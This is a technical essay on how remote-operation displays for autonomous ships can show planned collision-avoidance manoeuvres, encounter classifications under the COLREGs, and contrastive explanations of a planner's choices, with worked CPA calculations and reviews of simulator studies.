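On an autonomous ship the computer proposes the manoeuvre as well as working out its consequences, but the arithmetic is the same. With east first and north second, an immediate turn of 30° to starboard gives own ship a velocity of (12 sin 30°, 12 cos 30°), or (6, 10.39) knots. The target's velocity is still (−12, 0). The method used earlier for the original courses then gives:

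**v** = (−12, 0) − (6, 10.39) = (−18, −10.39)

**r** · **v** = 4 × (−18) + 4 × (−10.39) = −113.6

**v** · **v** = 18² + 10.39² = 432

TCPA = 113.6 / 432 = 0.263 hours, or 15.8 minutes

**r** + **v** × TCPA = (−0.73, 1.27)

CPA = √(0.73² + 1.27²) = 1.46 nautical miles

The signs in the fifth line show which side the ships pass on. At closest approach the target is 0.73 miles west and 1.27 miles north of own ship, so it has already crossed her bow. Own ship reaches the target's track seven minutes later and passes 2.9 miles astern of it.

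Drawn in six-minute steps, the same manoeuvre looks like this:

| Minutes after the turn | Own ship (east, north) | Target (east, north) | Range (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.60, 1.04 | 2.80, 4 | 3.69 |
| 12 | 1.20, 2.08 | 1.60, 4 | 1.96 |
| 15.8 (closest approach) | 1.58, 2.73 | 0.85, 4 | 1.46 |
| 18 | 1.80, 3.12 | 0.40, 4 | 1.65 |

An operator who compared only the three regular marks would put the smallest range at 1.65 miles. The error is small here, but it always makes the plan look safer than it is.

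The start time matters more. The calculation assumes that own ship turns now, and each minute of delay reduces the CPA by 0.07 miles. If the system waits until the target is 3 miles away, as in the earlier example, own ship turns after a little over nine minutes and the CPA is 0.78 miles, about half the figure for an immediate turn. A display should therefore calculate the CPA from the planned moment of the turn. An operator who tried the same 30° turn on the trial manoeuvre without entering the delay would get 1.46 miles and might think the two systems gave conflicting results.

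### How the drawing misleads

A planned manoeuvre drawn as a clean line looks more certain than it is. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) found that participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen next, but also observed a tendency toward passive decision-making. It is therefore worth knowing where such lines can be wrong.

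The most visible fault is that the line moves. At one run every five seconds, Jose and colleagues' planner would choose a manoeuvre afresh more than 110 times before the turn in the running encounter. When two manoeuvres have almost equal penalties, a small change in the target's measured speed can change the choice, and the operator sees the track jump. To reduce these jumps, their software simulates all the ships five seconds ahead, runs the planner again and repeats the process until the planner first departs from the autopilot's course or speed. The operator then sees a decision some time before it is due. The far end of the line is still only a rough guide, though, because the trajectories represent immediate decision steps rather than long-term manoeuvres.

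A moving line also makes approval ambiguous. If the operator approves a 30° turn and the planner has changed it to 35° by the time own ship turns, it is unclear whether the approval still holds. A designer could freeze the approved plan and have the system ask again when the new plan differs from it by more than a set amount. The previous track could stay on the screen in a fainter shade to show the operator what changed. However, a frozen plan can go out of date, and a second request takes more of the operator's time.

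Another fault is that the target's track, like the CPA, is calculated as if the target will hold its course and speed. Jose and colleagues programmed the targets in their scenarios to sail straight and take no avoiding action, so the drawn predictions were more reliable there than they would be at sea. Suppose own ship makes her 30° turn and, five minutes later, the target follows its own route and turns 30° to port. The CPA falls from 1.46 miles to 0.45, but for a while nothing on the screen would change. After a target finishes manoeuvring, IMO allows radar one minute to show the new trend and three minutes to show the target's new predicted motion. The operator's first clue may be the gap between the target's echo and the track drawn for it. A designer can make this gap easier to spot by leaving the earlier prediction in place and marking where the target should be by now.

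A target's track is uncertain even when it holds its course. IMO's standards allow errors in the CPA of 0.5 to 0.7 miles after three minutes of steady tracking, and of 1.6 to 2 miles after one minute (95% limits in its test scenarios). Good AIS data can be more accurate, but a line drawn from the first minute of radar tracking might show a CPA of 1.46 miles when the ships are on a collision course. Waiting three minutes for a better track uses up a third of the time before the turn. A designer might instead draw the early track as a widening band, or grey it out until the tracking has settled. Similarly, the *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes live bars or heatmaps on the chart that show how well path following and collision avoidance perform under the current level of noise. An operator can take in a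 shaded area quickly, but it covers more of the picture than a line does. Under IMO's standards, plotting data should not hide radar echoes, and the observer should be able to clear unwanted data within three seconds. The same rules would suit a planned track that runs over a small, unmarked echo.

The last fault is in the predicted motion of own ship. Jose and colleagues generated the candidate trajectories with a kinematic model, which describes a ship's motion without the forces that cause it. This simplification matters little for their vessel, an agile boat 8 metres long, but a loaded cargo ship takes time to start swinging and then loses speed in the turn. If own ship turned at 10° a minute, she would need three minutes to reach her new course and would then be about 280 metres to port of the line on the screen. The CPA would be 1.34 miles instead of 1.46. That loss is modest, but the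 ship would seem not to be following her plan, and an operator might suspect a steering fault and take over in the middle of a correct turn.

Furuno has radar users enter the ship's turn rate and rate of change of speed so that the trial manoeuvre is accurate. IMO's 1995 standards left such modelling optional. *Holistic collision avoidance decision support system for watchkeeping deck officers* describes each possible manoeuvre as a change of course combined with a rudder angle, and the system's display marks the time window for the one the officer selects. For a remote operator, it would probably be enough to show a curved track based on the ship's present load and speed, with a mark for the moment when the turn should become visible. An officer in Jose and colleagues' study said that choices matter more on ships with high inertia because these ships respond slowly.

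### When navigators see other ships' routes

If straight-line prediction is the weak point, ships could share their intended routes. Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Are You Planning to Follow Your Route?* with 24 experienced navigators in bridge simulators, half at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg and half at Solent University in Southampton. Their electronic chart could show the next seven waypoints of every participating ship. An extra layer predicted where two ships would meet if both kept to their routes at their current speeds. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, had worried that crews would use this information in place of radar and the view from the window.

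Each of the six scenarios involved three ships in calm weather and good visibility, and lasted about half an hour. Twelve navigators sailed each one with the shared routes and twelve others without them. The instructors chose situations in which the routes might change a decision. In one, radar showed no sign of a problem, but the routes showed all three ships arriving at the same point. In another, set in the Dover Strait, the routes suggested that no ship needed to act, although relying on that could break the COLREGs.

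| Average over all scenarios | Without routes | With routes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance when taking action (nautical miles) | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| CPA after the action (nautical miles) | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Breaches of the COLREGs (total) | 2 | 11 |

Navigators who were shown the routes acted slightly earlier and passed slightly further apart, but broke the rules more often. Eight of the 11 breaches occurred in the crossing scenarios. The researchers had too little data for a statistical test. They also counted an action as a breach even if the crews had agreed on it by radio, and they recorded the radio traffic but did not analyse it, so some of the 11 may have been sensible arrangements between ships. The increase in breaches is still plausible, because a navigator who can see that another ship will turn away in two miles has a reason to ignore a duty to give way that applies now.

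The navigators liked the function. In 68 of 71 questionnaires they said that it improved their situation awareness, and in 48 that they had based a decision on it. Of the 24 navigators, 17 trusted the routes most of the time or always, yet 14 rated the risk of relying on them too much as high or extremely high. A shared route is correct only while the crew follows it, and the chart does not show whether it is doing so. When a ship turns to avoid traffic, her old route stays on everybody else's screen until someone aboard enters a new one. The researchers thought it hardly conceivable that crews would keep doing this in ordinary traffic, and they wanted the chart to make it more obvious when a ship has left her route. Participants also complained that the routes overlapped and were all the same colour, even with only three ships on the chart.

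The navigators in the experiment were steering their own ships and looking at other ships' voyage plans, whereas a remote operator judges an avoiding manoeuvre that software has proposed. Operators will probably still tend to assume that a ship will follow its drawn line and that a good CPA makes a manoeuvre acceptable. They could make the same mistake in the running encounter, where the CPA is equal for both turns and only the track shows that the turn to port crosses ahead of the target. An operator who has just come back to the screen after a quiet hour may well look at the CPA first.

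Shared routes could still improve the planner's predictions, and the operator's screen would then show a bent track for a target that is about to turn. The operator would need to know whether the software drew a track from a broadcast route, which may be out of date, or from the target's present course, which doesn't account for the target's plans.

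## Showing the detected vessels and the collision rule applied

Operators can make sense of a planned track only if they know which vessels the software took into account and which rule it applied to each. Van de Merwe and colleagues show this information in the analysis and input layers they add to the planned manoeuvre.

### The analysis and input layers

In the group's head-on example, the analysis layer colours two vessels. The red one poses the highest risk because its predicted CPA is below the system's minimum. The orange one is not on a collision course, but the system has to allow for it while own ship turns. Labels beside the symbols give the encounter and vessel types, such as HO for head-on and MV for motor vessel. An indicator around own ship shows where the ship can manoeuvre within six minutes. Tables beside the radar picture give more data on the targets and list the factors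 used to choose a safe speed.

In the running encounter, the target would be red, with CR (crossing) and MV beside it. The orange colour helps when a plan looks odd. For example, the system might plan a turn of 45° instead of 30° because a fishing boat is lying two miles away on a bearing of 030°. An operator who sees only the red target could mistake the larger turn for an error, but would quickly see the reason for it if the boat were shown in orange.

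The indicator around own ship is easier to misread because it covers only the first 1.2 miles of the planned track. The fishing boat lies beyond that distance, so the indicator would show free water in the boat's direction.

Whether a target is red depends on the smallest CPA the system accepts. *Safety of autonomous shipping* (Porathe, 2019) cites a guideline from the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, of 2 miles in the open sea and 1 mile in restricted waters. In the running encounter, a 30° turn would give a CPA of 1.46 miles, so the target would stay red with a 2-mile limit but not with a 1-mile limit. Own ship would have to turn about 42° to meet the 2-mile limit.

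Navigators accept much smaller passing distances in busy waters. *COLREGs-Informed RRT* (Enevoldsen, Reinartz and Galeazzi, 2021) uses a comfort zone that other researchers estimated from AIS tracks off southern Denmark, an ellipse 8 ship lengths long and 3.2 wide. Another vessel could pass about 220 metres from the side of a 135-metre ship like *Genbu* without entering this zone. A display with a 2-mile limit would turn most of the traffic in such waters red, and the operator could no longer use the colour to pick out the dangerous ship. The limit should therefore appear next to the CPA in the target table.

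The input layer marks every vessel the system has detected with a green circle and gives a first classification of the ship and the encounter. In this layer, the tables also show sensor status.

### How software classifies an encounter

A program can classify most encounters from the target's bearing and heading, both measured from own ship's bow. In *Staying on Spec*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) count a target as head-on if it lies within 10° of the bow and is heading within 10° of the opposite course. Own ship must give way to a crossing target if it lies between 10° and 112.5° to starboard and its heading is between 10° and 170° to port of own ship's. The 112.5° limit comes from Rule 13 of the COLREGs, under which a vessel approaching from more than 22.5° behind the beam (90°) is overtaking.

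For the running encounter the calculation goes like this:

1. The target bears 045° and own ship heads 000°, so the target lies 45° to starboard, which is between 10° and 112.5°.
2. The target heads 270°, which is 90° to port of own ship's heading and therefore between 10° and 170°.
3. Both angles fit a crossing with the target to starboard, so own ship gives way under Rule 15.

The target's crew should reach the same conclusion. From their bridge, own ship bears 225°, or 45° off the port bow, so their ship is the stand-on vessel and holds its course.

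The angles do not show whether there is a risk of collision, so the software needs a separate test for it. Dietrich and colleagues compare the range with the distance covered in a set time at the vessels' relative speed. Eriksen and colleagues require the CPA and the TCPA to be within set limits. With a TCPA limit of 15 minutes, the target in the running encounter would have no encounter label for the first five minutes, although its CPA is zero from the start. An operator might think the software had missed it. A note such as "CPA 0, no action before 15 min" would distinguish a vessel that the system will deal with later from one that it has classed as harmless.

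A vessel's label also needs to persist as its bearing changes. Under Rule 13, an overtaking vessel must keep clear until it is past, and a change in its bearing does not turn the encounter into a crossing. The state machine that Eriksen and colleagues built behaves similarly, because a vessel can change category only by first returning to the "safe" state. This prevents the label from flickering, but if the software mistakes a crossing vessel for an overtaking one because the first radar track was poor, better data will not correct the label until the encounter counts as safe. The operator could spot such a mistake more easily if the display showed how old the label was and which angles the software had used to assign it.

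Another weakness is that the state machine has a single category for overtaking and being overtaken, although the duties are opposite. Eriksen and colleagues suggest comparing the two speeds to tell which vessel is overtaking. On a display, OT would be ambiguous without a second label for own ship's duty, either GW (give way) or SO (stand on).

### When two systems disagree

Rule 13 sets a numerical limit for the overtaking sector that both crews can look up, but a difference of a few degrees in bearing can still reverse the duties. A faster vessel approaching own ship from 110° to starboard is crossing, and own ship must give way. At 115° it is overtaking and must keep clear.

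Rule 14 has no such number. Its text, reproduced in *Aeolus Ocean* (2023), describes a head-on situation by what a navigator sees: the other vessel ahead or nearly ahead, and at night her masthead lights nearly in line or both her sidelights. Programmers have to turn this into degrees, and their limits can be wider than the 6° of the court decisions. Dietrich and colleagues chose 10°, and Eriksen and colleagues use 22.5°, following earlier researchers who wanted to keep small errors from changing the classification.

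Suppose own ship heads north at 12 knots and another vessel 6 miles away, bearing 352°, is on a course of 164° at 12 knots. The ships will collide in about 15 minutes. The target lies 8° off the port bow, and its course is 16° from the exact opposite of own ship's. The table shows the result under each limit, with a mirror-image target on the starboard bow for comparison.

| Limit for head-on | Target at 352°, course 164° | Target at 008°, course 196° |
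|---|---|---|
| 6° from opposite courses | Crossing, own ship stands on | Crossing, own ship gives way |
| 10° for both bearing and heading (Dietrich and colleagues) | Neither rule applies | Neither rule applies |
| 22.5° (Eriksen and colleagues) | Head-on, own ship turns to starboard | Head-on, own ship turns to starboard |

The middle row shows a gap between the definitions of crossing and head-on encounters. The starboard target is too close to the bow to count as crossing, but its heading is too far from opposite to count as head-on. An operator would therefore see a vessel on a collision course with no rule displayed beside it. A designer could close the gap by adjusting the definitions so that they meet. Dietrich and colleagues tested their method on model vessels no more than 2.6 metres long.

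The port-side target matters more because its label changes what own ship does. With the 6° limit, the operator sees CR (crossing), SO (stand-on) and a straight planned track. With the 22.5° limit, they see HO (head-on), GW (give-way) and a track that bends to starboard. Each display is internally consistent, but an operator who considers the encounter head-on and sees the ship hold her course may well take over, believing that the software has failed.

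The most useful mark for explaining the disagreement is the measured angle beside its limit, for example "16° from opposite, head-on limit 6°". It shows that the software has measured the encounter correctly and that the dispute is about the limit. The rule number would only repeat what CR or HO already shows, and the bearing helps only a little because the operator can read it off the radar. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* calls for displays that trace the COLREGs rule behind a decision, and in a borderline case that trace has to include the limit. Most encounters are not close to a limit, so the mark could appear only within a few degrees of one to reduce clutter.

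Rule 14 also requires a navigator who is unsure whether a situation is head-on to assume that it is. A program that only compares an angle with a limit has no measure of doubt, so it cannot follow this instruction unless somebody builds in a margin. The wide limit that Eriksen and colleagues use has roughly that effect. It is also the safer choice for the port-side target, whose crew see own ship 8° off their starboard bow. They should turn to starboard whether they treat the encounter as head-on or crossing, and a turn to starboard by own ship widens the gap.

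Dietrich and colleagues represent doubt differently. They calculate the region the other vessel could occupy at each moment, given waves and other disturbances, and then find the best and worst result of each test across that region. If a target's course is 172°, give or take 4°, it lies between 4° and 12° from opposite, so it passes the 10° test at one end of the range and fails at the other. A display could then show "HO?" instead of a definite classification, and the operator would know to apply Rule 14's instruction themselves.

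### What a correct label leaves out

The COLREGs define encounters between two vessels. Eriksen and colleagues classify each vessel separately and add up the penalties for all of them, which works for a planner but can leave an operator with contradictory labels. In the running encounter, suppose a new vessel is 4 miles west and 4 miles north of own ship, heading east at 12 knots. Own ship must give way to the original target and stand on for the new one, and all three would reach the same point after 20 minutes. If own ship immediately turns 30° to starboard, she passes 1.46 miles from each, but she crosses ahead of the new vessel and does not hold her course, as Rule 17 requires her to do. An operator who sees GW beside one target and SO beside the other cannot tell from the labels which duty the planner put first.

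The other two vessels are also head-on to each other. Both should turn to starboard, so neither will stay on the straight track drawn for it. A display that labels only encounters with own ship does not show this. Porathe uses the crowded waters around Skagen, at the northern tip of Denmark, to show how giving way to one ship can create a conflict with the next. When several labels conflict, the display should at least show which target determined the planned turn.

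Van de Merwe and colleagues left these cases out of their test material. In each of the 70 traffic situations they created, own ship was in conflict with only one vessel. They also excluded bad weather and technical failures. These limits make an experiment easier to control, but good results would not show how well the layers work in the traffic where operators need them most.

The group included 12 situations in which the target was restricted in its ability to manoeuvre, for example because it was refuelling. If a ship laying cable approaches from port, the two angles make own ship the stand-on vessel, but Rule 18 overrides this and requires own ship to keep clear. Software can detect the restriction from the status that the other crew enter in their AIS, or from the lights and shapes the ship displays, if a camera can make them out. If the crew forgot to update the AIS, the label MV is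 wrong, and so is the duty based on it. The display should therefore show where the vessel type came from.

In fog, Rule 19 applies instead and neither vessel is stand-on, so in the running example the operator could no longer count on the target to hold her course. Porathe notes that "restricted visibility" has no definition in metres, and that a ship in clear air may be meeting one hidden in a fog bank. He suggests that the software compare radar with camera images. If radar shows a vessel at 3 miles and the camera shows nothing in that direction, the label "Rule 15" may be wrong.

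Local customs are harder to display. An officer on the *Stena Carisma*, a fast ferry between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn, told Porathe that his ship kept out of the way of everything that moved. The ferries between Helsingborg and Helsingør do so in most situations. If the target in the running example is such a ferry, the software could correctly label it as the stand-on vessel and turn own ship to starboard, only for the ferry to turn to port to pass behind own ship. The two would then pass much closer than the display predicted, even though both were trying to keep clear. A note such as "ferry, often gives way" might prevent this, but someone would have to record these habits for each area and keep the records up to date.

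### Vessels the system has not detected

All of these errors leave something on the screen for the operator to question. A vessel that the software has not detected leaves nothing, so this error is probably harder to notice. The operator can check a label such as CR by looking at one target, but to notice a missing vessel they have to question whether water that looks empty really is. No experiment seems to have compared how well operators notice wrong labels and missing vessels on a ship display.

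The operator's chances depend on where else the missing vessel appears:

- If the radar shows the vessel as an echo, the missing green circle gives the error away.
- If only a camera shows the vessel, the operator has to compare two pictures taken from different viewpoints, one looking down on the traffic and one looking out from the ship.
- If the vessel appears only on a shore radar, the operator depends on another station to call.
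- If no sensor has picked it up, the operator cannot find it.

Designers can show some gaps in detection on the display. When the software loses a vessel it was tracking, the display can keep a mark at the last known position. It can also shade areas the sensors cannot cover, such as the water behind a headland or inside a heavy rain shower, so that operators can tell them from empty water. The sensor status in van de Merwe and colleagues' tables only partly helps, because a working radar can still miss a small wooden boat.

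### Porathe's argument for showing the system's reading

The people aboard a vessel are best placed to notice that an autonomous ship has not detected it. Porathe, who works in design at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, proposes a web page on which other ships and shore stations could see which vessels an autonomous ship has detected, and therefore which she has missed. In his example, the ship has the AIS signal of one named vessel and an unidentified echo on her port quarter. The skipper of a fishing boat would only have to look for their own symbol, whereas an operator would have to search the whole picture for a vessel they did not know existed.

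He also wants the ship to show that she is in autonomous mode, with an "A" on her AIS symbol and a purple light at night, and to broadcast her intended route. To support this openness, he cites the collision between the ferry *St. Germain* and the bulk carrier *Adarte* in the English Channel. The pilot of the *Adarte* saw the ferry on radar and assumed that she would cross ahead of him on her usual way to Dover, so he treated the encounter as a crossing and made a series of small turns to starboard. The ferry was in fact turning slowly to port to follow the outside of the traffic lanes. Nobody aboard her noticed the pilot's small turns, and she sank with the loss of several passengers. The pilot had detected the ferry but chosen a rule for a manoeuvre she was not making. If her officers had been able to see "crossing, giving way" displayed beside their own ship, they would have had a chance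 to correct him by radio.

In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS* (2019), Porathe partly accepts the opposing view that an autonomous ship needs no special marking if she follows the COLREGs, since people could learn to predict a ship that always keeps to the rules. But he argues that the rules leave room for interpretation, so a ship may apply Rule 19 when the people around her would not. Software that looks far ahead may also turn for a conflict that nobody else can see yet. He would therefore like the ship to behave as a human navigator would, which would reduce the need for explanations.

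His proposal has practical weaknesses too. The vessels that sensors miss are often small and lack AIS, and their crews are the least likely to have a chart screen or time to consult a web page. Porathe describes the Norwegian waters planned for the container ship *Yara Birkeland* as full of leisure boats and kayaks in summer. A kayaker would see a purple light, but it shows only that the ship is steering herself, not that she has detected the kayak.

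People could also rely on the information too much. A crew who see their own symbol on the page may assume that the ship will keep clear, although it may have put their vessel in the wrong category. Navigators broke the COLREGs more often when they could see other ships' routes, which suggests that this danger is real. Porathe has little evidence for his proposal. In a simulator study, 11 professionals gave generally positive feedback, but they were judging shared routes, and nobody has tested whether crews would check a list of detected vessels or act on what they found.

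The argument is stronger for a remote operator, who has a duty to check the ship's reading and a screen made for the purpose. Porathe, in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*, later aimed to build the same transparency into remote operation centres, for operators who must quickly grasp a situation after a long quiet period. *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, a concept paper on decision support for remote operators, also proposes that the centre run its own copy of the ship's software, so that the operator still has a picture to work from during short breaks in the communications link. In the example encounter, the copy could keep moving the target along its track with the label CR beside it. It could not add a vessel that came into radar range after the link failed, so the screen would need to show the time of the last real detection.

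## Showing alternative manoeuvres and the reason for the choice

An operator who sees CR and GW beside the target knows that own ship has to keep clear, but not why the system chose to turn 30° to starboard. In the running example, own ship could also turn 60° or slow down, and with any of the three manoeuvres the target would pass ahead of own ship, in line with Rule 15.

A contrastive explanation gives the reason for choosing one manoeuvre rather than a named alternative. Jose and colleagues adopted this form because social science research suggests that people who ask "why" about a complex event usually have an alternative in mind. The explanation can be short, since it only has to cover the difference between two manoeuvres. The reasons it can include depend on how the planner compares manoeuvres.

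### How the planner compares manoeuvres

In model predictive control, a controller predicts the results of its possible actions, begins the best one, and soon predicts again. Most versions search for the best action by numerical optimisation, which can settle on a mediocre answer in complicated traffic. Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro, in *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection*, avoided the search by simulating every manoeuvre on a short list. Their planner works in five steps:

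1. It lists the candidates. The minimum is 13 changes of course, from 90° to port to 90° to starboard in steps of 15°, each combined with four engine orders (keep speed, slow ahead, stop, full astern). That makes 52 candidates, including the original route at normal speed.
2. It simulates where own ship would go under each candidate, using a model of the ship, her autopilot, the wind and the current. The other vessels sail in straight lines.
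3. It gives each candidate a cost for collision risk, breaches of the COLREGs, danger of grounding, and departures from the planned course and speed.
4. It chooses the candidate with the lowest total.
5. It starts again with fresh data a few seconds later.

For each target and each future moment, the cost of collision risk is:

risk = K × (relative speed)² × (1 / time from now)^p × (safe distance / predicted distance)^q

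K is a weight, and the risk is zero when the vessels are farther apart than the safe distance. Johansen and colleagues typically set p to 1 and q to 4, so halving the distance makes the risk 16 times as large, and doubling the time until the predicted encounter halves the risk. Relative speed matters because a faster collision releases more energy. The planner adds a fixed penalty at any moment when the candidate breaks Rule 14 or 15, and scores the candidate only on its worst moment with the worst vessel.

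The person who sets the weights therefore decides much of the ship's behaviour. Johansen and colleagues chose theirs so that the ship turns rather than slows unless turning is much more dangerous, in line with Rule 8. They warn that tuning takes time because the settings affect one another, and that it raises legal and ethical questions beyond the COLREGs. An operator who sees only the chosen manoeuvre cannot tell how far the weights, rather than the traffic, determined the choice.

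### Building a contrastive explanation

The planner that Jose and colleagues used simply adds seven costs, each representing an objective that a navigator would recognise. Software can therefore compare two manoeuvres one objective at a time. It compares the proposed manoeuvre first with the original route and then with one alternative.

The software selects as the alternative the manoeuvre it rates best among those with a given characteristic: a lower speed, a turn to port, a turn to starboard, or a course closer to or farther from the original route. In the study, the researchers chose the characteristic for each encounter by guessing what a seafarer would ask about.

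The software then selects the reason in two steps:

F = { f : f(proposed) < f(alternative) }

reason = the f in F with the largest f(alternative) − f(proposed)

The set F contains only the objectives on which the proposed manoeuvre does better. The software shows only the objective in F with the largest gain, so that the operator has little to read.

A cost of 38 would mean nothing to a navigator, so the software expresses collision risk as the CPA, a breach of the COLREGs as the number of the rule, and the penalties for course and speed as the size of the change. It inserts these measures into ready-made sentences. The proposed track is shown in white, the alternative in orange and the original route in faint red. A table lists the course and speed for each, with the explanation in a tinted box below the manoeuvre it concerns.

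The alternatives come from the planner's own list, and it has already chosen the candidate with the best score, so every explanation favours the proposed manoeuvre. A vessel that the software has missed affects none of the scores, so the comparison will look just as convincing.

### The method applied to the running encounter

In the running encounter, an operator might ask why the system prefers a turn of 30° to starboard to an equal turn to port, or to slowing to 6 knots on the same course. The calculation for the two alternatives, which ignores the time the ship takes to turn or slow, goes like this:

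| | 30° to port | Slowing to 6 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Own ship's velocity (east, north) | (−6, 10.39) | (0, 6) |
| Relative velocity **v** | (−6, −10.39) | (−12, −6) |
| **r** · **v** | −65.6 | −72 |
| **v** · **v** | 144 | 180 |
| TCPA | 27.3 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Target's position from own ship at TCPA | 1.27 east, 0.73 south | 0.80 west, 1.60 north |
| CPA (nautical miles) | 1.46 | 1.79 |

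After the turn to port, own ship crosses the target's track 1.7 miles ahead of the target. If own ship slows instead, the target crosses 2 miles ahead of it.

The costs in the next table are invented, but they are of the kind a planner would compare.

| Manoeuvre | Collision risk | COLREGs | Course change | Speed change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° to starboard (proposed) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
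| Original route | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| 30° to port | 2 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| Slowing to 6 knots | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 8 |

Compared with the original route, the starboard turn scores better on collision risk (by 38) and on the COLREGs (by 5). The software displays collision risk as the reason, perhaps worded as "CPA 1.46 miles instead of 0", which is also the reason a navigator would give.

The chosen manoeuvre's only advantage over the port turn is 10 points for COLREGs compliance, so the explanation would cite Rule 15. This explanation is more useful than the first because the two turns do not differ in CPA.

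The third comparison is less satisfactory. The starboard turn does better only on speed, by 7 points, so the sentence might read "Keeps 12 knots instead of 6". This is true, but slowing would leave a third of a mile more between the ships. The formula leaves this out because it excludes every objective on which the proposed manoeuvre does worse. An operator who reads only the box could conclude that slowing has no advantage.

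The sentence also overstates the planner's preference here. If the penalty for slowing were 3 instead of 7, slowing would total 4 and the planner would choose it. A better sentence would name the largest gain and the largest loss, for example "Keeps 12 knots instead of 6, but passes 0.33 miles closer". This version takes longer to read, so a designer could use it only when the rejected manoeuvre is safer.

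### When the cost does not match the reason

In the invented costs, both turns have the same collision risk because they have the same CPA. Under the formula of Johansen and colleagues, the port turn would have only about a fifth of the starboard turn's risk cost, because after the port turn the ships close at 12 knots instead of 21 and come closest 11 minutes later. If a display translates that cost into a CPA, the operator sees 1.46 miles for both turns and cannot tell that the planner rates them differently.

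Their test for Rule 15 causes a further problem. It treats two ships as crossing only if their predicted courses after the manoeuvre differ by more than 68.5°. If own ship turned 30° to port and held that course, it would differ from the target's by only 60°. The turn would then carry no penalty for breaking Rule 15, although it takes her across the target's bow. Johansen and colleagues say that a different angle may suit some vessels better. The invented 10 points are based on a planner that uses the courses before the turn.

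Johansen and colleagues' planner also favours starboard by penalising a change of course to port more than an equal change to starboard. They set this penalty with the COLREGs in mind, but the planner counts it as a cost of changing course, so an explanation drawn from it would tell the operator that the starboard turn departs less from the original course, even when both turns are 30°. Jose and colleagues' planner includes an extra cost for transitions and may behave differently. Still, anyone designing such a display should check each sentence it shows against a few encounters worked out by hand, because a correct comparison of costs can still produce a wrong reason.

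Uncertainty also makes the choice harder to explain. In one simulation, Johansen and colleagues had the planner allow for errors of 1 metre per second in the other vessels' speed and 3° in their bearing. The ship then stopped and let the traffic pass, whereas without this allowance it had found a way through. It stopped because of what the vessels might do, so a box showing the CPA along their drawn tracks would make the stop look unnecessary.

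### What four mariners thought of the explanations

Jose and colleagues showed their display to four mariners who held or had held management-level deck officer certificates. Each session took 30 to 45 minutes and included four trials. In each trial, the mariner watched a traffic video that began before the ship was due to turn, and accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre. Mariners could pause and rewind the video.

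The first two trials each had one other vessel, either head-on or crossing, and all four mariners accepted both plans. Trial 3 had two vessels approaching head-on, and three mariners declined the plan. Trial 4 resembled the encounter in which own ship must give way to one vessel and stand on for another, and one mariner declined the plan.

The three mariners who declined in trial 3 wanted to speak to the other vessels and then make a manoeuvre that breaks a COLREGs rule. No explanation of the planner's costs could have addressed this, because none of its candidate manoeuvres begins with a radio call. The mariner who accepted said that the comparison with the alternative had helped.

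Afterwards, the mariners rated the explanations from 0 to 10 on six questions. They found the explanations useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, and they liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that they had enough information to make a decision. The display lacked the radar plotting, electronic chart functions and camera picture that navigators expect. Their answers also suggested more work when they had to react quickly. One mariner had largely ignored the explanations in the first trial because the drawn track was enough, while another thought they could shorten reaction times when several ships were nearby.

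Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves and suggested options with different CPA and TCPA values. One thought reduced-speed alternatives were unnecessary because ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision. That may be right in open water, but where shoals leave no room to turn, an operator will want to know what slowing down would achieve.

The study gives good reason to develop the idea further but little evidence that it improves decisions. Its four participants are too few to represent the profession, and nobody did the same trials without explanations. The researchers did not score the decisions, so we cannot tell whether the refusals in trial 3 were mistakes. The software had perfect data on every vessel's position, and there was no land to avoid. Jose and colleagues add that the novelty of the display may have raised the ratings. Their conclusion that the explanations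 are "effective" therefore goes further than the results, which mainly show that experienced mariners liked them.

### Showing every course and speed at once

A display can show all the alternatives, which avoids the problem of choosing the right one to show. *A ship collision avoidance system for human-machine cooperation during collision avoidance* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a display that plots changes of heading on the horizontal axis and changes of speed on the vertical axis. Each point is a manoeuvre, and the software colours it red if it would bring own ship within the safety distance of another vessel. An asterisk marks the manoeuvre the software recommends. Engineers call the red region a velocity obstacle.

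With a limit of 1 mile in the running encounter, the red region at 12 knots would extend from about 20° to port to 20° to starboard. If own ship kept its present course, it would leave the region by slowing to about 8.3 knots. At 6 knots no course would be red. An operator could see at a glance that a 15° turn is too small and that both a 30° turn and a drop to 6 knots are safe. The contrastive method would need a separate comparison for each manoeuvre.

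The operator can also propose a manoeuvre by picking a point, and an alarm sounds if the point is red. This would suit the mariners who wanted to choose their own alternatives. When there are several vessels, each adds its own red region, so the operator can see which vessel rules out which manoeuvres.

However, the red region contains no information about the COLREGs. In the running encounter it is symmetrical, so a program that picks the smallest safe change of course could turn either to port or to starboard. Huang and colleagues deliberately left the rules to the operator. In one of their simulations, own ship has to give way to a vessel heading south-west, and the software recommends a turn to port. The operator must notice the error and move the chosen point to starboard, or the system will carry out the recommended turn. A second colour for manoeuvres that break a rule would make the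 error easier to notice.

The plot also does not show when the closest approach occurs, and the operator has to work out where each point would take the ship on the chart. The edges of the red region are approximate because the software simplifies the ship's motion. Huang and colleagues found that a manoeuvre just outside the region could fall inside it at the next calculation, so that the ship turned back and forth. An operator should therefore choose a point well clear of the edge.

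They suggest that operators could use a related measure, which reaches 1 when no safe manoeuvre remains, to see how long they can wait before acting. A give-way vessel that waited until then would break Rule 16, which requires early action. It would be better to use the measure to show how quickly the safe area is shrinking.

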